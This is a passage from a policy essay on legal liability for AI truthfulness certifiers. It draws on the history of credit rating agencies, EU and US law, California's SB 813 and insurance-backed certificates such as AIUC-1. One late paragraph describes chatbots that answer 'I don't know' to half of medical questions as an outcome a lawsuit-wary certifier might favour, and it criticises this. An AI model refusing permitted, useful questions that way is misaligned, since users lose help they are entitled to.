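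Agencies could still rate the deals and investors could still use the ratings, but the ratings no longer appeared in the document that created the liability. The relief was still in force in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform and nine other signatories asked the SEC to withdraw it.

The attorney general of Massachusetts argued that the SEC could instead have recognised new agencies willing to accept the liability, according to the legal blogger Hamilton (2011). Nobody knows whether any would have come forward. If an agency earned a hypothetical $100,000 for rating a $1 billion deal, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of having to cover the full $1 billion would cancel out the fee. A small agency might therefore have found accepting liability even less attractive than Moody's did.

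Even full enforcement of Section 11 would have missed some of the worst ratings, because it covers only registered securities, while SIV notes and most CDOs were sold privately.

Dodd-Frank's other, more modest change lets investors suing for securities fraud base their claim on an agency's knowing or reckless failure to investigate the facts behind a rating, or to have them checked by someone independent of the issuer. Investors do not have to show that the agency meant to deceive them, but carelessness alone is still not enough.

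### Europe's middle course

In 2013, the EU gave investors a right to sue rating agencies, under Article 35a of its regulation on the agencies. An investor does not need a contract with the agency, but the agency must have broken one of the regulation's listed rules, intentionally or through gross negligence, and the breach must have affected the rating. The investor must also have relied on the rating reasonably or with due care.

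Under Article 35a, an agency that follows the rules owes no damages for an honest mistake in a rating, but one that let a salesman influence a rating could have to pay. Investors will have difficulty proving a breach because the evidence will usually be in the agency's own files. National courts decide what "gross negligence" and "reasonably relied" mean, so the same conduct could lead to different results in different countries.

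### Who could sue an AI certifier?

Suppose a certifier passes a chatbot as truthful after a careless test, and people act on the chatbot's false answers. Compared with a credit rating agency, the certifier would have a weaker version of one free-speech defence and a stronger version of the other.

If a certifier states that a chatbot gave false answers to 2 per cent of test questions, it could hardly call that a prediction, because the claim describes past results that anyone with the test records can check. But the truthfulness of a chatbot used by millions is plainly a matter of public concern, so an American court might require proof that the certifier knew its certificate was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

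A hospital group would be better placed to sue than an ordinary user. If it commissioned a certificate before choosing a chatbot, it would have a contract with the certifier. If the developer paid for a test meant for a few named hospitals, those hospitals would form the kind of limited group that California's courts recognise. Someone who just saw a badge on a website probably would not qualify. Wider circulation lets a bad certificate mislead more people and makes it harder for any of them to sue.

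The person suing would then have to connect the certificate to a loss. CalPERS could do this because its rules prevented its managers from buying notes without a good rating. A hospital whose rules allowed only certified chatbots could do the same, but few individuals could prove that a certificate changed their decision.

Even a user who relied on the badge might struggle to prove that it caused the harm. Suppose a chatbot is certified as answering 2 per cent of questions falsely when the true figure is 4 per cent, and the user would otherwise have picked one that really had a 2 per cent error rate. Half of the false answers would have happened anyway, so the chance that the bad certificate was responsible for any particular one is 50 per cent. Civil courts generally require more than that. If the true error rate were 5 per cent, the chance would be 60 per cent and the user might win.

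The total harm is much easier to establish than any one person's share. Over a million questions, an error rate of 4 per cent instead of 2 means 20,000 extra false answers. A public authority could fine the certifier on that basis without tracing each answer to a victim. Fines would also help where a falsehood costs each user $20 or $30, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The history of the rating agencies also supports public enforcement, since governments won the biggest payments from them.

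### Carelessness, recklessness or any mistake

The legal standard determines which certifiers would have to pay. Under a negligence standard, a certifier is liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Under a recklessness standard, it is liable only if it ignored a serious risk that it knew about or that was obvious. Under strict liability, it pays for a wrong certificate however careful it was.

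| What the certifier did | Recklessness | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested properly but missed a rare fault | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Accepted the developer's figures without an easy check | Depends on what it knew | Probably liable | Liable |
| Passed a system that it knew had failed | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Under strict liability, victims would not need the certifier's internal emails to prove fault, and a certifier that paid for every mistake would have good reason to invent better tests. Bradshaw (2020), a law student writing in the *Lewis & Clark Law Review*, argues that investors could already try to hold rating agencies strictly liable by treating ratings as defective products. Bradshaw also wants negligence to replace recklessness as the standard in other claims against the agencies.

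Strict liability is too harsh for truthfulness certificates. A test based on a sample of questions will sometimes give the wrong result by chance, and a fee of $250,000 could not cover the losses of millions of users. A recklessness standard is too lenient, because a certifier could avoid liability by not looking closely. Managers at S&P who chose not to retest old securities avoided learning exactly how bad those securities were.

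Negligence is the best of the three, as long as the law says what reasonable care involves. For example, the law could require a certifier to run its own tests, keep the results, and check that the model it tested is the one on sale. A court would then ask whether the certifier had reasonable grounds for its grade, as the Australian judges did with S&P.

Records would make such claims easier to prove. In 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed a bill requiring large frontier developers to commission yearly audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), each audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the information it reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. Those audits check compliance with the law rather than truthfulness, but the same rule would suit a truthfulness certifier.

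### When the certificate protects the developer

Lawmakers can also make the conflict worse through the liability rules they attach to a certificate. The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given immunity to anyone sued over injury or property damage caused by a certified AI model, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows how far the bill would have limited liability. If a company noticed serious safety problems with a certified driving system, sent out cars using it anyway, and one killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the system's developer. The private certifier might lose its state approval, but the bill provided no other penalty. The committee's analysts warned of a race to the bottom among certifiers competing for customers.

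Such a certificate could be very valuable even if the test behind it were poor. A developer that expected to pay $100 million a year in damages would gain up to that amount each year from immunity. This is an extreme form of regulatory licence. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

Supporters of the bill, including a group of academics and civil society experts, made the usual case for private verification, and a voluntary scheme does have to offer developers some benefit. But the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, had a good answer. A developer can already tell a court that it met a respected standard, and the court can decide how much that proves, so immunity would matter most when the standard was bad.

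By the committee's April 2025 hearing, the bill's author had agreed to replace the immunity with the weaker presumption of reasonable care described earlier. SB 813, as enacted in September 2026, dropped the presumption too. Under the law, a developer's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable. Approved verifiers may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

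This is a much better rule. A certificate now helps a developer in court only as far as a judge or jury believes it, and the injured person's lawyer can attack a certifier with a record of easy passes. Developers therefore have some reason to hire a credible certifier. But they also have a reason to avoid a thorough one, because a critical report could be used as evidence against them. The law does not require developers to hire a certifier, so those worried about a critical report can choose not to.

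### Certificates backed by insurance

An insurer could penalize a certifier for inaccurate tests without waiting for anyone to sue. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which works with the accountants' institute on a certificate for AI agents, links its AIUC-1 standard to insurance. The idea is that a business whose agent meets the standard can buy cover against losses the agent causes.

Suppose an insurer thinks a certified agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million claim. Its expected cost is $200,000 a year, so it charges $250,000. If the test was too generous and the real chance is 4 per cent, the expected cost is $400,000 and the insurer loses $150,000 a year on average. It would gladly pay $50,000 for a test that revealed the error. An overly harsh test would also hurt the insurer, because it would charge too much and lose the customer to a rival. A rating agency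 paid by issuers had no comparable reason to want accurate ratings.

The insurer cares about accuracy only when errors cause losses it has to pay for. If a chatbot gives a million people slightly wrong financial advice and none of them sues, the insurer loses nothing. It also has little reason to worry about harm that exceeds the policy's limit or that the policy excludes. This incentive also depends on liability law. If California had granted certified developers immunity, their insurers would have had fewer claims to pay and less reason to test carefully.

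An insurer can also charge more to cover a risky agent instead of refusing to certify it. That may suit the insurer and its customer, but the public would see the certificate without knowing about the higher premium. If the insurer's own certifier finds a serious fault, publishing it could help victims win claims that the insurer would have to pay.

Incentives also depend on who bears the losses. A firm that designs the standard and sells the policies may earn a commission while another insurer pays the claims. It would then profit from selling more policies, at least until the other insurer noticed the losses and withdrew. A contract that made the firm pay part of every claim would reduce this conflict.

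Insurers can also misjudge risk when their own money is at stake. The American insurer AIG sold protection against losses on CDOs, so it had good reason to want accurate ratings, but it misjudged the risk so badly that it needed a government rescue in September 2008. AI insurance could fail in a similar way, because thousands of insured businesses may use the same model. A fault in that model could bring claims from all of them at once, much as falling house prices damaged mortgage securities that had seemed separate. Insurance is probably most useful for common, measurable failures, such as an AI sales agent promising customers discounts that don't exist, because an insurer would soon have enough claims to correct its tests.

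### Would certifiers leave or become too cautious?

The best evidence that liability can drive certifiers away comes from July 2010, when four agencies refused at the same time and a public market stopped. A young industry with few competent firms would be even more fragile, since a single large judgment could bankrupt a specialist that tests chatbots.

But accountants have accepted Section 11 liability for decades and continue to audit companies. The agencies' position in 2010 was unusual because issuers badly needed their ratings, and the exemption disappeared overnight with nothing to limit the damages. The agencies could also expect the SEC to give way first. Their refusal shows that sudden, open-ended liability can fail, but it doesn't show that certifiers will never accept any liability.

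Some AI industry trade groups want auditors to face legal consequences. In a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis of California's AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups opposed the bill and said that auditors should answer for "misconduct, negligence, if not ethical violations". They also called the present AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". Opponents of a bill may ask for strict conditions partly to delay it, and a small auditor might be unable to afford the insurance. Still, these groups would find it hard to argue later that liability for negligence is unreasonable.

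Liability could also make certifiers too cautious. Dimitrov and colleagues found that corporate ratings became stricter and false warnings more common after Dodd-Frank raised the penalties for generous ratings. The SEC had already blocked the largest increase in liability, so the agencies may have been responding more to fear of lawsuits and regulators than to any damages they paid.

An AI certifier that could be sued only for passing bad systems would have a similar bias. It might prefer a chatbot that answers "I don't know" to half of all medical questions over one that gives many more useful answers but makes a few mistakes, because nobody would sue over the useful answers users never got. A scoring rule fixed in advance that penalizes needless refusals would leave the certifier less room to protect itself this way.

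A cap on damages would help with both problems. If a careless certifier had to pay up to ten times its fee, it would risk $2.5 million on a $250,000 test, which a small firm might be able to insure. The law could remove the cap for a certifier that knowingly passed a failing system. Victims would recover only a fraction of a large loss from the certifier, so they would still need to be able to sue the developer for the rest.
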